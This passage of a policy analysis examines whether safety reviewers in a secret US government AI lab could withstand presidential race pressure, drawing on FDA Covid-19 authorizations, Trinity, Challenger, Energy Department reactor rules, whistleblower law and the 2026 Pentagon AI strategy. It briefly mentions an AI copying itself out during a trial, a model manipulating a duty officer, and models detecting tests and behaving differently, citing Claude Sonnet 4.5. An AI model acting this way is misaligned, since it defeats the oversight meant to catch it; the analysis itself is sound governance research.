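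The letter is weak evidence because it is one person's memory of another person's remark. Pfizer's account is more informative. On the day of the announcement, its head of vaccine trials told the news site STAT that the company had stopped testing volunteers' samples in late October while it discussed with the FDA whether to drop an early analysis planned for 32 cases. Testing resumed the day after the election, and by then there were already 94 cases. If Pfizer had kept to the original plan, Trump might have had good news before the vote, but he wouldn't have had a vaccine, because the two-month rule prevented an application before the middle of November.

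### When one state is applicant, reviewer and customer

Pfizer could refuse to apply because it didn't work for the president. In a government AI lab, the developers who ask for permission to deploy, the reviewers who judge the system and the agencies that use it would all be part of the same government. The president could order the developers to apply and the agencies to use the system.

Government agencies were already applying to the FDA to authorize treatments in 2020. The FDA addressed its March authorization of hydroxychloroquine to Rick Bright, who ran an agency in the health department that develops emergency medicines, according to a letter cited by the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis. His agency had formally requested the authorization. Bright later said that department leaders had pressed him to make the drug widely available, and that he lost his post in April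 because he resisted. The department disputed this. Its preparedness office was the formal applicant for convalescent plasma.

The government itself applied for both treatments that the FDA authorized on weak evidence. The FDA refused the Henry Ford hospital group's application for hydroxychloroquine that summer, though by then the evidence against the drug was much stronger. But a government applicant has no reputation with customers to protect, and its head can lose the job for declining to apply.

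If a company ran the lab under contract, some of this buffer would survive. The company could refuse to certify a system or withdraw from the contract, although a president could respond by invoking the Defense Production Act.

### The public, the states and other countries

A vaccine does little good if people won't take it. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults who would definitely or probably get a Covid-19 vaccine fell from 72% in May 2020 to 51% in September, while Trump was talking about having a vaccine before the election. If the White House had obviously overridden regulators, fewer people would have taken the vaccine it wanted them to take. This restraint depended on the public knowing about the override and being free to refuse the vaccine.

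Soldiers and lab staff are much less free to refuse. From 1998 the Pentagon ordered troops to take an anthrax vaccine and punished those who refused. The troops won in court in 2004, when a judge found that the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine for inhaled anthrax. They could sue because the program was public. In a classified lab, the closest thing to public confidence would be the willingness of officers and researchers to rely on a system. Their reluctance would be a real restraint if the system were plainly unreliable, but a much weaker one if it worked well and its dangers were hidden.

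State governments distributed the vaccine, so their doubts mattered too. In September 2020 New York announced its own panel to check the FDA's decisions, and California and other western states formed another in October. Both panels endorsed the Pfizer vaccine within days of the FDA's advisers and caused almost no delay, but the White House knew that states might not accept an authorization that looked suspicious. Abroad, the World Health Organization's stricter draft criteria helped Marks defend the two-month rule, while Britain's early authorization gave Meadows a reason to hurry him.

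A classified project has no equivalent of a state panel, but allied governments could still review it, since some of their experts have the necessary clearances. Under a secret agreement of 1943, the United States needed Britain's consent to use the atomic bomb against another country. Churchill gave it in July 1945 without a cabinet discussion. An ally that depends on American protection and shares the fear of China may not be a demanding reviewer.

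### Leaks and resignations

The press reported Meadows's threat to Hahn within hours, and the two men discussed the coverage in a second call the same day. Someone who leaks classified information risks prison and is easier to find when few people have access. Leaks still happen, but they may come too late to affect a decision. The New York Times learned of the warrantless surveillance program in 2004 but held the story for about a year at the government's request, publishing it after the presidential election.

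A threat to resign is also much weaker when the work is secret. In August 2020 Marks told Reuters that he would resign if the government approved a vaccine before trials had shown it to be safe and effective. The threat was credible partly because he could have explained his reasons on television. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany wasn't building a bomb, security officials insisted that he not tell his colleagues why.

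Staff at private AI companies have faced a milder version of this. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. A government scientist who described a classified system would risk a criminal charge and couldn't safely appeal to the press.

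Resignations can slow a lab even if the public never learns of them. Few people can build frontier AI systems, and a lab that lost a quarter of those it had in a week would fall behind. A director would have to take it seriously if a large group of them threatened to quit. A few safety reviewers leaving on their own would be easier to ignore, and their absence might even speed the project up.

### Whistleblowers with security clearances

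The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects most federal civil servants who report lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). A reviewer in a government lab could therefore report a dangerous deployment that broke no law. If the information is classified, the Act doesn't protect disclosures to the press, only reports through approved channels such as an inspector general or the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation. The Act also excludes the NSA, the CIA and other intelligence agencies, whose staff have separate and weaker rules.

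Federal employees who report a problem as part of their ordinary duties must prove actual retaliation, while other whistleblowers need only show that the report contributed to their punishment. Reporting problems is a safety reviewer's job, so reviewers, who are best placed to object, have the harder case to prove. Senators Chuck Grassley and Ron Wyden have a bill that would remove the difference, according to Capitol Releases.

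An inspector general is an agency's internal watchdog, and some have clearance for its secret work. In an intelligence agency, an employee with an "urgent concern" can take it to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. But the legal definition of "urgent concern" excludes differences of opinion about public policy, and a lab director could argue that a dispute over four more months of testing is a policy disagreement.

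The system failed at first in 2019, when an intelligence officer complained about Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress on the Justice Department's advice. The committees received it after the inspector general told them it existed and the dispute became public. Trump dismissed that inspector general in April 2020 and about 17 others in one night in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled the 2025 dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate anyone. At the Pentagon, the secretary can also stop an inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, though Congress must be told.

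The AI Whistleblower Protection Act wouldn't fill these gaps. Grassley and five other senators introduced it in May 2025. Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). A House draft from June 2026 also included whistleblower protections (Semafor, *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*). The draft's sponsors split it into 11 bills, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

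The main benefit of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is that employees could warn of a danger even when their employer has broken no law, as LawAI points out. But the bill is about companies. It defines an employer as a "person" engaged in commerce, and courts normally presume that this word doesn't include the federal government. It also protects only lawful disclosures and doesn't mention classified information. If a company ran the lab under contract, its employees would probably be covered, while civil servants doing the same work would not.

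Gitau and colleagues support the bill but find other gaps that would matter here. It would not protect outside evaluators who test a lab's models under a partnership agreement, or someone who went public after every official channel had failed. An employee would also have to show that the employer failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger, and the employer could argue that any response, even a cosmetic one, was appropriate.

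| Buffer in 2020 and 2021 | Did it need publicity? | Closest counterpart in a classified lab | How much would survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria that companies already had | Partly | Written criteria, perhaps shared with the defense committees | Some |
| Public advisory committee | Yes | A closed panel with clearances | Little |
| A company's choice of when to apply | No | None in a state-owned lab; a contractor's right to refuse | None, or some under a contract |
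| Press leaks | Yes | Leaks that risk prison | Little, and often too late |
| Resignations | Mostly | Resignation without explanation, or many researchers leaving together | Little, unless many leave |
| States and foreign regulators | Mostly | Allied governments with clearances | Little |
| A public that could refuse | Yes | Users who don't trust the system | Little |
| Congress | Partly | Notice to committees, with some details going to at most 12 members | Some |

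The amounts in the last column are judgments, since no classified AI lab exists to check them against.

### A secret deployment wins no votes

Secrecy would also remove one reason to hurry. Trump wanted plasma before the Republican convention and a vaccine before election day because voters would notice. A president gains no votes from an AI system that voters have never heard of. He could also back down more easily, because nobody outside the project would know that he had demanded speed. This supports the view that a government lab would be cautious.

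The FDA record suggests that secrecy would bring a modest benefit by removing the election motive. The documents show that motive in three of the seven decisions (plasma, the second hydroxychloroquine request and the two-month rule). The White House got a partial override on plasma and failed on the other two. The four decisions without a documented election motive include two full overrides and two partial ones, although it is unclear whether the White House was behind the 2021 licence. Secrecy would mostly have removed the motive in cases where publicity had already helped to defeat it. This is a rough count of seven cases with mixed motives.

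Race framing can push a president to hurry even without pressure from voters, because a president who sincerely believes that China is weeks away has the same reason to rush in secret as in public. Presidents can also end the secrecy when it suits them. In August 1980, about ten weeks before the election, President Carter's defense secretary announced that the United States had developed aircraft that were very hard to detect by radar. Ronald Reagan accused the administration of giving away a secret to win votes, while officials said leaks had forced the announcement. A president who planned to announce a victory over China before an election would have an electoral reason to rush a secret system.

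### What has happened to the FDA's and CDC's buffers since 2025

Much of what protected reviewers in 2020 was custom, and the formal protections were thin. *Scientific Integrity* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined the FDA, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the NIH and the health department's preparedness office, and found that none had a procedure that defined political interference or explained how to report it. The four agencies found no formal internal complaint of interference between 2010 and 2021, which includes the disputes over Covid-19 treatments and vaccines. Yet employees at three of them told GAO in interviews or through a confidential hotline that they had seen what they considered interference. Some didn't report it because they feared retaliation, and others because they didn't know how or assumed that their leaders already knew.

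An absence of complaints is therefore poor evidence that nobody is interfering, especially in a classified lab, where staff would have even more reason to keep quiet. At a GAO roundtable after the 2022 report, experts said that influence becomes inappropriate when it interferes with the integrity of the scientific process or distorts the science behind a decision. Outsiders can judge whether either has happened only if they can see the science.

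By March 2025 the health department and its agencies had carried out three of GAO's seven recommendations and partly carried out the other four, with new policies that defined political interference. The training was optional, and only 120 FDA employees, fewer than 1% of the staff, had taken it. In May 2025 Trump ordered agencies to return to the scientific integrity policies of January 19, 2021, which predated all the new ones.

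The FDA officials changed too. In March 2025 Marks resigned after health department officials told him to resign or be fired. He wrote that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wanted "subservient confirmation of his misinformation and lies". That May his successor, Vinay Prasad, overruled FDA reviewers by limiting new Covid-19 vaccines to older people and those at higher risk. He overruled them in favor of caution, and the FDA published his memos explaining the decision.

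In June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines and chose their replacements. In August the White House fired the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, less than a month after she was sworn in. She told a Senate committee that Kennedy had demanded she approve the new committee's recommendations in advance, which he denied. Several senior CDC officials resigned in protest and publicly explained why.

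All this happened in public, so publicity alone can't protect reviewers from a superior willing to accept the criticism. Resistance had more effect when it came from people the health secretary couldn't dismiss. In September 2025 California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine advice, and health insurers promised to keep covering the vaccines the old committee had recommended. In March 2026 a federal judge suspended the appointments of most of Kennedy's new advisers while a lawsuit by medical groups continued.

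The drug company Moderna succeeded more quickly. In February 2026 the FDA refused to review the company's new flu vaccine, in a letter Prasad signed. Moderna published the letter, and about a week later the agency agreed to a review. A contractor in a classified AI lab couldn't legally show a letter like that to anyone without a clearance.

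## Safety reviewers who work inside the project they review

The FDA judges products that other organizations make. If its reviewers reject a vaccine, the manufacturer loses money but the agency does not. Reviewers at a government AI lab would judge a system that their colleagues had spent months building, and rejecting it would delay a project that their director's job depended on.

Safety reviewers who work inside a project also tend to bear the burden of proof. A drug stays off the market until its maker persuades the FDA to approve it, so an unsure FDA reviewer can keep asking for data. But work on a project goes ahead on schedule unless somebody stops it, so an unsure reviewer there may have to prove that the system is dangerous.

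### What an AI reviewer would lack

Nobody has the kind of experience with advanced AI that the FDA drew on for its two-month rule. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in September 2025 that many existing tests covered tasks far below the level needed to cause a catastrophe. She wants "limit evals", which would test, for example, whether a model could guide an amateur through designing and releasing a biological weapon. They would be expensive, and she warns that a mature science of testing might not develop in time.

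A lab could adopt a waiting period, such as 60 days of monitored use by a small team before anyone else gets access. The length would be arbitrary, but a president could shorten it only by openly changing the rule. However, monitored use inside the lab is already deployment. An AI system could copy itself elsewhere on the second day of the trial, whereas volunteers in a vaccine trial mostly risk their own health.

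FDA reviewers who lost an argument over a drug or vaccine could still win it later and have the product withdrawn, but reviewers of an AI system couldn't do that once it had escaped. The FDA's reviewers could also read the same daily count of Covid-19 deaths as the president. Reviewers at a secret lab might be unable to dispute an estimate of China's progress because they hadn't seen the intelligence behind it. A wrong estimate might not be recognized later either, because if the lab deployed early and China turned out to have nothing, officials could say that speed had kept the country ahead.

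### The first atomic bomb test

The Manhattan Project had to judge the safety of its own bomb in secret, during a war. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could start runaway fusion in the air and burn up the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes how he took the idea to Hans Bethe, a fusion expert who headed the project's theoretical division. Meanwhile, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the bomb's design, took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe calculated that the danger was extremely unlikely, and the project went ahead.

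The writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton, reported in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had been more than about three in a million. That would have been a numerical safety criterion, but Bethe denied in 1976 that any such probability had existed.

Three project scientists wrote up the calculation in a 1946 report, a year after the test. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, they concluded that the air would always lose more energy than the reactions produced, however hot it became. They added that the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support, and they asked for more work.

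The review of whether the bomb could ignite the atmosphere seems to have been sound, although nobody outside the project checked it. Teller raised the question three years before the test, so answering it delayed nothing, and physicists could calculate the answer. Some doubt remained. When James Conant, a senior overseer of the project, saw the flash, he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

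The people who worried about radioactive fallout had less time. President Truman had delayed his meeting with Stalin and Churchill at Potsdam until mid-July 1945, partly to find out whether the bomb worked. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted the test done before the talks began on July 17. The chief meteorologist, Jack Hubbard, had recommended a date later that week, and he forecast thunderstorms for the night of July 15. Rain could wash radioactive dust onto nearby ranches.

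Groves kept the July 16 date, but he and Oppenheimer postponed the explosion from 4 a.m. to 5:30 a.m., when the storm had passed. Weeks earlier, when the project doctor James Nolan brought him a plan for fallout, Groves had asked whether Nolan was a propagandist for the Hearst newspapers, but he accepted monitoring teams and an evacuation plan.

The Trinity test succeeded, and Truman heard the same day. Fallout burned cattle on ranches to the northeast. The Army evacuated nobody and told the press that an ammunition store had exploded. Five days after the test, Stafford Warren, the Manhattan Project's medical chief, wrote that the site was too small for another such test and that nobody should live within 150 miles of the next one.

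The fallout reviewers got a 90-minute delay, though the meteorologist had wanted days. Their case is closer to the AI example than Teller's because they disputed a date the president cared about and had only a forecast to support them. The test took place after Germany had surrendered, so the original race was over, but Truman wanted the result in time for talks with Stalin.

### The Challenger launch

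Morton Thiokol, a NASA contractor, made the space shuttle's booster rockets, whose joints relied on rubber seals called O-rings to hold in hot gas. On the evening of January 27, 1986, its engineers advised NASA against launching the shuttle Challenger below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall well below freezing that night.

Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster program, attacked the data from Thiokol's engineers. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* explains that gas had also leaked past the seals on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to show that cold wasn't the cause. One Marshall manager, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol asked for a private break, and one of its executives told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put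 on his management one. The managers then reversed the advice not to launch without their engineers' agreement. The next morning the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

The officials who gave the final approval to launch Challenger didn't know that Thiokol, the booster contractor, had first advised against it. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* concluded that they were "highly unlikely" to have launched if they had known all the facts. It also found that Thiokol had changed its advice to please a major customer. A contract can allow a company to refuse to certify an AI system, but similar pressure could lead the company to back down, as Thiokol did within a few hours.

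Nobody thought to invite NASA's safety staff to the call the night before the Challenger launch. At the Marshall Space Flight Center, safety staff reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. After earlier damage to the booster seals, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, had placed a formal restriction on further launches, but he then waived it before every flight. An Energy Department or Pentagon AI lab could easily have safety staff who report to the head of development and restrictions that a project manager can waive.

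The president was due to give his State of the Union address that evening, and reporters heard rumors that the White House had wanted the shuttle in orbit. The commission questioned everyone with a key role in the decision, and all of them denied under oath that any outsider had pressed for a launch. The pressure came from NASA's own schedule, which aimed for 24 missions a year by 1990, up from nine in 1985.

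The Rogers Commission's account of the Challenger accident "has dominated discourse about Challenger", according to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center. In 1996 the sociologist Diane Vaughan disputed part of it, arguing that the managers had broken no rules and that NASA had gradually come to treat damaged seals as normal because shuttles kept landing safely with them. If she was right, a government AI lab could lower its standards without any pressure from the president, because each early deployment that ended well would make the next warning easier to dismiss.

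NASA responded by creating a safety office that reported to the head of the agency. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and investigators found that the safety staff still depended on the shuttle program for much of their money.

### Three reactors by July 4

The Energy Department's reactor program of 2025 and 2026 is the closest precedent, because Trump used both race framing and emergency framing to start it. In his order of May 23, 2025, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), he cited the energy emergency he had declared in January and accused the government of "ceding the initiative to foreign nations". He told the energy secretary to approve at least three test reactors, with the goal of each sustaining a nuclear chain reaction by July 4, 2026, the country's 250th birthday. Research reactors usually take at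 least two years to build, according to Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear office from 2022 to 2024.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which works largely in public, normally regulates commercial reactors. Trump's order classed the test reactors as research and placed them under the Energy Department, so the department responsible for meeting the deadline also judged whether the reactors were safe. Trump also told the energy secretary to give each applicant a team that included the officials with power to approve or oppose its application. The team had to help the applicant get a quick decision, and every member reported directly to the secretary.

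Department staff then rewrote the safety rules. Brumfiel (2026), in *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules*, compared more than a dozen new orders with the old versions and found that the staff had cut over 750 pages, about two-thirds of the total. They replaced seven security directives, totaling more than 500 pages, with a single 23-page order. They changed a ban on most discharges of radioactive material into public sewers to a recommendation that companies avoid them. They also dropped the requirement that one engineer take responsibility for each critical safety system.

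The best-known change was the removal of ALARA, a principle that requires operators to keep radiation doses as far below the legal limit as they reasonably can. Energy Secretary Chris Wright approved the removal in January 2026. According to Brumfiel, staff seem to have started removing it the previous August.

Some staff objected at a meeting in Idaho in the summer of 2025, where they raised the subject of radiation from test sites. Seth Cohen, the department lawyer in charge of Trump's nuclear orders, replied that perhaps 70 people lived near the Utah site. A staff member answered that there were lots of babies, according to records ProPublica reviewed.

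The department had shown the new rules to the companies but not to the public, so outside experts couldn't object. After Brumfiel's article appeared, Lyman (2026) complained in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* that the vague new standards left the companies too much discretion. Huff said she would have wanted a public discussion.

The department posted the rules online about a month after the article. It said the rules maintained safety standards and that it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort", according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). The copies the reporters had seen were marked "Approved". By then two companies had completed their preliminary safety analyses. The leak forced the department to publish the rules but came too late to influence them.

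The reactors were on time. The Department of Energy (2026) announced the second on June 18, and a fourth followed on July 4. Officials had to read Trump's order generously to reach that count. He had asked for a pilot program outside the national laboratories, but three of the four reactors were at Idaho National Laboratory, and one of those was built under a successor program, according to the Department of Energy.

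The program's supporters have a reasonable case. Boise State Public Radio's *Red, white and glowing blue* (2026) reports that Nick Touran, an engineer at a company outside the program, told NPR that the industry had never done anything this fast. Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* argues that testing small prototypes early is safer for the industry than discovering problems in its first commercial plant. Even Huff thinks ALARA deserves another look, because some regulators applied it too strictly.

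The successful starts are weak evidence that the cuts were safe. The first reactor ran below 100 watts and without coolant, according to assistant secretary Theodore Garrish's *Reactor Pilot Program Update*. That run could hardly have tested the rules on guards, waste or groundwater.

The program fits the definition of an override because the department's leaders changed the criteria to meet a date. The evidence for this is mostly the timing and the order's instruction to revise the rules within 90 days. It is harder to say that anyone overruled the reviewers, because safety staff in Idaho wrote the new rules. Judged by those rules, no reactor started prematurely.

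The department can rewrite its own orders without telling the public, but it had to publish its proposal to relax welding and respiratory protection standards before changing them because those standards are federal regulations. An AI lab's criteria would be easy to change if they were only internal orders. The Pentagon already has a board that can waive AI requirements Congress hasn't written into law.

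### Whether seven safety features would have stopped the FDA overrides

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven features to protect a government AI lab against mistakes of this kind. The White House's disputes with the FDA provide a rough test of them.

| Feature | What it would add | Would it have stopped an override in 2020 or 2021? |
|---|---|---|
| Information escalation | Regular reports to leaders, an emergency message channel and a formal way to dissent | No, because the leaders already knew of the objections |
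| Pause protocols | Thresholds that halt work, and power for any technical employee to call a halt | Possibly the hydroxychloroquine authorization |
| Board oversight | Binding votes by technical experts | Probably hydroxychloroquine and possibly plasma, but not the Pfizer licence |
| Audit and risk monitoring | An inspector of the safety process, and a separate team that estimates the risk | No, but it would have left a written record |
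| Geopolitics division | Staff who track rivals' progress and plan for crises | No, because no rival was involved |
| Verification project | Tools to check that other countries are keeping an AI treaty | No |
| Automated research plan | Limits on what AI systems may do in the lab's own research | No |

The board is the strongest of the seven. Technical teams would have to present a safety case to it before training a model, after its main training, before any internal use, and each time the model gained access to new systems or data. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. In March 2020 nobody could have written a credible safety case for hydroxychloroquine, because there was almost no evidence. A board might still have approved it, since many doctors wanted something to give dying patients, but two or three skeptics could have blocked it. Francis Collins of the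 NIH and other scientists objected to plasma, and with votes on such a board they might have insisted on the extra study.

A board would not have helped Marion Gruber in 2021. The evidence for Pfizer's vaccine was strong, so a board would probably have approved the licence as soon as anyone presented it. The dispute was over how long the review should take and who should lead it, and the director would still have controlled both. To prevent a director from overriding reviewers in this way, the board would also have to approve changes to the review team and its timetable.

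Under the pause rules, any technical employee could stop a training run through a duty officer, who would be kept away from the model so that the model couldn't manipulate them. The employee would have to justify the halt within about an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The president could also order a halt, but only the board could make the final decision to restart. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker can pull a cord that stops the production line.

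The power to pause the launch would probably have saved Challenger, because NASA's top officials didn't know about the engineers' objections, and the engineers could have held the launch until someone above Marshall asked why. In the FDA case, Meadows, Azar and Woodcock all knew what the reviewers thought and wanted to go faster anyway. A president under race framing would also know the reviewers' concerns and want to go faster, so a pause would only bring the disagreement to the president sooner.

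Hastings-Woodhouse recommends handling dissent through the NRC's process, in which a panel of three experts, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, rules on a technical objection. The employee can stay anonymous by sending a representative, and can appeal. Gruber lost control of the Pfizer review four days after she explained her timetable, so a panel that needed several weeks would have ruled too late unless the decision had to wait for it. Even at the NRC, officials told ProPublica anonymously that colleagues now think twice before raising anything the White House might dislike.

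These features could also make an override more tempting. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the lab may be able to train a much more advanced model before a complete safety case for it is possible, so she expects pauses. A board that applied her standard honestly might refuse everything for a year or more. A president who believed China was weeks away would then want to get rid of the board.

### Whether Congress can protect the people who refuse

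Trump fired Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 after Hanson spoke about the agency's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. The NRC was Hastings-Woodhouse's closest model for a board with binding authority.

For 90 years the law seemed to allow Congress to protect officials like Hanson from removal. In 1935 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission to cases such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the court overruled that decision six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses that power must be removable at will. Chief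 Justice John Roberts wrote that Congress "may not foist" independent agencies on the president, as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*.

The court didn't fully define executive power, but it said that an agency exercises it when carrying out a congressional mandate "against private parties". A board that supervised only a government lab wouldn't act against private parties, so its lawyers could argue that the ruling doesn't cover it. That argument is probably weak, because blocking the president's use of the government's own system interferes with control of the executive branch more directly than regulating companies does, especially if the system is a weapon. Roberts accepted that some offices lack executive power, but his examples were certain courts and the Federal Reserve, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements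 Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, won a separate case that day. The Congressional Research Service reads the ruling as upholding its governors' protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition". Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes a narrower ruling that the administration hadn't let governor Lisa Cook argue her case before firing her. An AI safety board would have no comparable tradition.

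The lab's reviewers might have a better claim to protection from removal than the board. The court left open whether the president can directly remove "inferior officers", whom agency heads appoint and supervise. Before *Slaughter*, it had accepted protection for some of them if they had limited duties and made no policy. Congress may therefore be able to protect a reviewer who only measures and reports risks, but it may not be able to protect one who can block a deployment, because that reviewer would have much more power.

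Congress can still make firing board members less useful. The Congressional Research Service notes that the court has never questioned general rules of procedure for agencies, and that Congress could require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority. Suppose a law forbids the lab to deploy a system unless four of the board's five members approve it. Two members refuse, and the president fires both. The board now has three members and can't approve anything until the Senate confirms at least one more. If the law only let the board object, firing the two would end the objection.

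This rule would have worked against Meadows, who reportedly threatened one man's job and expected a result the same day. It would work less well against a president whose party controlled the Senate and could confirm replacements within days. A president could also claim that the law can't restrict the commander in chief's use of a military system, and deploy it while the courts considered the question. Even if everyone obeyed the rule, empty seats would also delay systems that the reviewers thought safe.

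Rules on removing reviewers also don't prevent a change in the criteria they apply. The Energy Department's leaders met the July 4 deadline with no public sign that they had fired the reviewers who applied the new rules. A president who wanted an AI system sooner could likewise change the criteria without firing reviewers, unless Congress had fixed the criteria in law. For a secret lab, Congress could put them in a classified annex, as it already does with details of intelligence spending, and the president would then need its agreement to loosen them.

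## What race language has done to US AI policy and to AI companies since 2025

The Energy Department met its July 4 deadline by rewriting safety rules that existed only as internal orders. In January 2026 the Pentagon, citing a race with other countries, created a board that can waive internal Pentagon rules when they slow down an AI project. US conduct on AI since 2025 is therefore more direct evidence about race framing than anything that happened at the FDA.

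### The Pentagon's order to hurry

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. In it, he tells commanders and senior staff to treat military AI as a lasting race in which "speed wins" and to judge risk trade-offs "as if we were at war" (Department of War, 2026). This combines race framing with emergency framing, and because he names no particular war or emergency, the emergency framing has no set end point.

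Several orders put this into practice. The Pentagon's AI office must arrange with vendors to deploy their newest models within 30 days of public release, and the department must treat this as a primary criterion when it buys models. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement that Congress hasn't written into law. Leaders of the main AI projects report every month on how fast they are deploying. Anyone who refuses the AI office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal.

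Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, oversees the board. The AI office used to report directly to the deputy secretary, but it has been part of Michael's organization since 2025, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). Michael therefore oversees both the people who deploy AI and the board that can waive the tests.

The memorandum is less clear about whether testing is itself a barrier. Hegseth orders staff to eliminate "blockers to" data sharing, hiring, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. He plainly wants more data sharing and hiring, so on a literal reading he might want more testing too. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that the listed items are themselves the blockers.

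His speech three days later supports the harsher reading. DefenseScoop quotes him contrasting the Pentagon's "peacetime science fair" with its adversaries' "wartime arms race". The Pentagon's own account of the speech, Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, lists "eliminating naysayers" as one key to faster progress.

The law professor Jessica Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that 30 days is "an extraordinary pace" for a department that spent years building its testing system. She added that the strategy doesn't mention any safeguards to replace the ones the board waives. There seems to be no public record of what the board has waived, so outsiders can't tell whether it waived only paperwork or waived tests of systems that soldiers already use.

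The 30-day limit is less reckless than it sounds, because it starts only when a company releases a model to the public. By then the company has finished its own safety tests, and a very large number of users have begun to find faults. The Pentagon would mainly be shortening its own tests of how the model behaves in military work. If a government AI lab kept its systems secret, nobody outside would have found any faults before the military started using the systems.

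In *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, object that the Pentagon measures success by how fast it adopts technology and not by whether the technology works. This is slightly overstated, because Hegseth also asks for a measure of each system's "mission impact", and future funding depends on both that and how much people use the system. Neither measure would show a fault that hasn't yet caused harm.

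### What "imperfect alignment" means

In the most quoted line of the strategy, Hegseth tells his staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means that a system pursues the goals its operators intended, but in an office it can also mean that everyone agrees. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, reads the line in the AI research sense and doesn't discuss any other reading.

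The text slightly favors the office meaning. Hegseth uses the word twice elsewhere, both times about agreement with policy. He says the strategy is "aligned with" the administration's AI Action Plan, and that the AI office must make sure older guidance "aligns with" the new orders. The line comes in a paragraph about deployment speed that doesn't mention how models behave. He discusses model behavior under the heading of responsible AI, where his concerns are political bias and companies' limits on military use.

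On the other hand, "imperfect alignment" is an odd way to describe a disagreement between offices, and some readers of a strategy about frontier models were bound to know the technical term. The department doesn't seem to have explained which meaning it intended.

Either meaning is bad for reviewers. If Hegseth meant AI alignment, he was accepting systems that may pursue the wrong goals. If he meant agreement among offices, he was telling staff to go ahead before every office had agreed, and the offices that test and certify systems are the most likely to hold out.

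CNAS accepts that the Pentagon should hurry, but it explains why this kind of fault is hard to find quickly. A misaligned system can do well in tests because its wrong goal happens to produce the right behavior there. Some models can also detect that they are being tested. In some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting a test more than 80% of the time, while its predecessor did so less than 10% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more. A reviewer with 30 days would have to work out whether a model that did well in tests would behave the same way in use.

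### Fewer people to do the testing

Eight months before the strategy, Hegseth had cut the office that checks whether weapons work under combat conditions. In opposing the cut, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) pointed out that Congress created the office more than 40 years ago because it feared that the military services weren't testing their weapons properly or telling Congress enough about them. Software has long been one reason for such testing. In 1991 a software timing error made a Patriot missile battery fail to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers.

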